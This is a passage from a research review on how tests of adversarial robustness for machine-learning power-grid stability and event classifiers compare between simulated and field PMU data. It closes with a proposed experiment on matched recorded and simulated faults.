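Some papers report tests on real grids, which can mean tests on simulated models of those grids. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Instability Pattern-Guided Model Updating Method for Data-Driven Transient Stability Assessment*, verified their method on the 39-bus system and the East China Power Grid system. A model of an actual grid has a more realistic layout and equipment, but its instabilities still come from a simulator. The same is true of the regional grid in Lu and colleagues' work on certification.

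*Towards Robust Stability Prediction in Smart Grids* is a clearer case of a misleading label. Its abstract calls the dataset "real-world", but the evaluation uses the Electrical Grid Stability Simulated Dataset, which contains 10,000 simulated outcomes for a star-shaped model with four nodes, three of them consumers. The researchers used a version expanded to 60,000 samples by including every arrangement of the three consumers. Unless they kept all six versions of each case together when they split the data, near-copies of training cases could appear in the test set.

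The inputs describe how quickly participants respond to electricity prices, how sensitive they are to those prices, and how much power they produce or consume. They do not include PMU readings after a fault. The model's reported accuracy of 98.1 percent and its 98.9 percent success at classifying attacks as unstable are therefore not field evidence about transient stability or short-term voltage stability.

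The best field evidence comes from a related task, event classification. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-based Power System Event Classification Models*, Cheng, Yamashita and Yu trained networks to tell normal operation from voltage, frequency and oscillation events. Their data came from 179 PMUs in the Eastern Interconnection (1,147 labelled samples) and 41 in the Western Interconnection (1,204 labelled samples). Each sample covered 12 seconds at 30 readings per second.

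The researchers attacked four versions of the classifier with full knowledge of the weights. The fast gradient sign method reduced the accuracy of all four to below 50 percent with a perturbation limit of 0.1 on the scale of the processed inputs. DeepFool needed smaller changes, and the average change that fooled a network was between 1 and 4 percent of the signal's size, measured as an L2 norm. In one example, a change of about 0.2 percent caused the network to misclassify normal operation as a generator event.

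These networks were trained on real signals, with real noise and gaps in the data, and small changes to their inputs still fooled them easily. This weakness is therefore not just a product of simulation. For the same task, *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models* (2024) likewise found that attacks significantly reduced the accuracy of simpler event classifiers on synthetic data from the 500-bus South Carolina system.

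The field data hint that the change needed gets smaller as the number of inputs grows. The basic network needed a change of 0.99 percent on the eastern data and 2.21 percent on the western, a ratio of 2.2. The eastern samples have 4.4 times as many inputs, and the square root of 4.4 is 2.1. A linear model would behave this way if its typical score and the L2 norm of its weights stayed the same as inputs were added. But the ratio is smaller for the other three versions of the network, and the two grids also had different mixtures of events.

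Applying these numbers to stability assessment would be a mistake, because an event classifier does not predict whether the generators will stay synchronized. A 12-second window has 360 readings per signal, compared with about three in a 100-millisecond window at the same rate, so an attacker targeting a fast assessor has far fewer readings to alter. Voltage events, the category closest to a short circuit, were also the hardest to disguise, which Cheng, Yamashita and Yu attribute to the sharp impulses in the signal.

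The 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues placed tighter limits on the attacker, who could not see the target's weights, could make at most 1,000 queries for each sample, and had to keep the noise within the normal range for noise. The best method still fooled the four target networks in 36 to 65 percent of cases. In the moments after a fault, an attacker would not have time to query a live assessor 1,000 times, so they would need a stolen copy of the model.

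### A test on matched records

None of these studies trained the same stability assessor once on simulated data and once on field data, then attacked both versions. There are too few recorded instabilities to do this, but researchers could still compare simulated and measured traces of the same events.

Researchers could start with recorded short circuits that the grid survived. They would simulate each fault with the grid's layout, generation and load at the time, give the recorded and simulated traces to the same assessor, and find the smallest change to each trace that flips the verdict. If the recorded traces consistently needed smaller changes, tests on simulated data would understate the assessor's fragility, and if they needed larger ones, the tests would overstate it. The western data contain 625 voltage events. With that many suitable faults, researchers could estimate the share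 of flipped verdicts to within about 4 percentage points.

This would measure only false alarms, since all the recorded cases would be stable. To test for false-stable verdicts, researchers could add recorded sensor noise and data gaps to simulated instabilities, then check the results against the few real separations on record. Tests on so few cases could reveal a serious failure but could not prove a model safe. If an assessor withstood attacks on five out of five recorded separations, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

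The same project could vary the simulator's settings one at a time: the ratio of stable to unstable cases, the density of samples near the boundary, the load model and the share of inverter-based plants. For the black-box tests, a second team should build the attacker's library with different software and without access to the defender's data.
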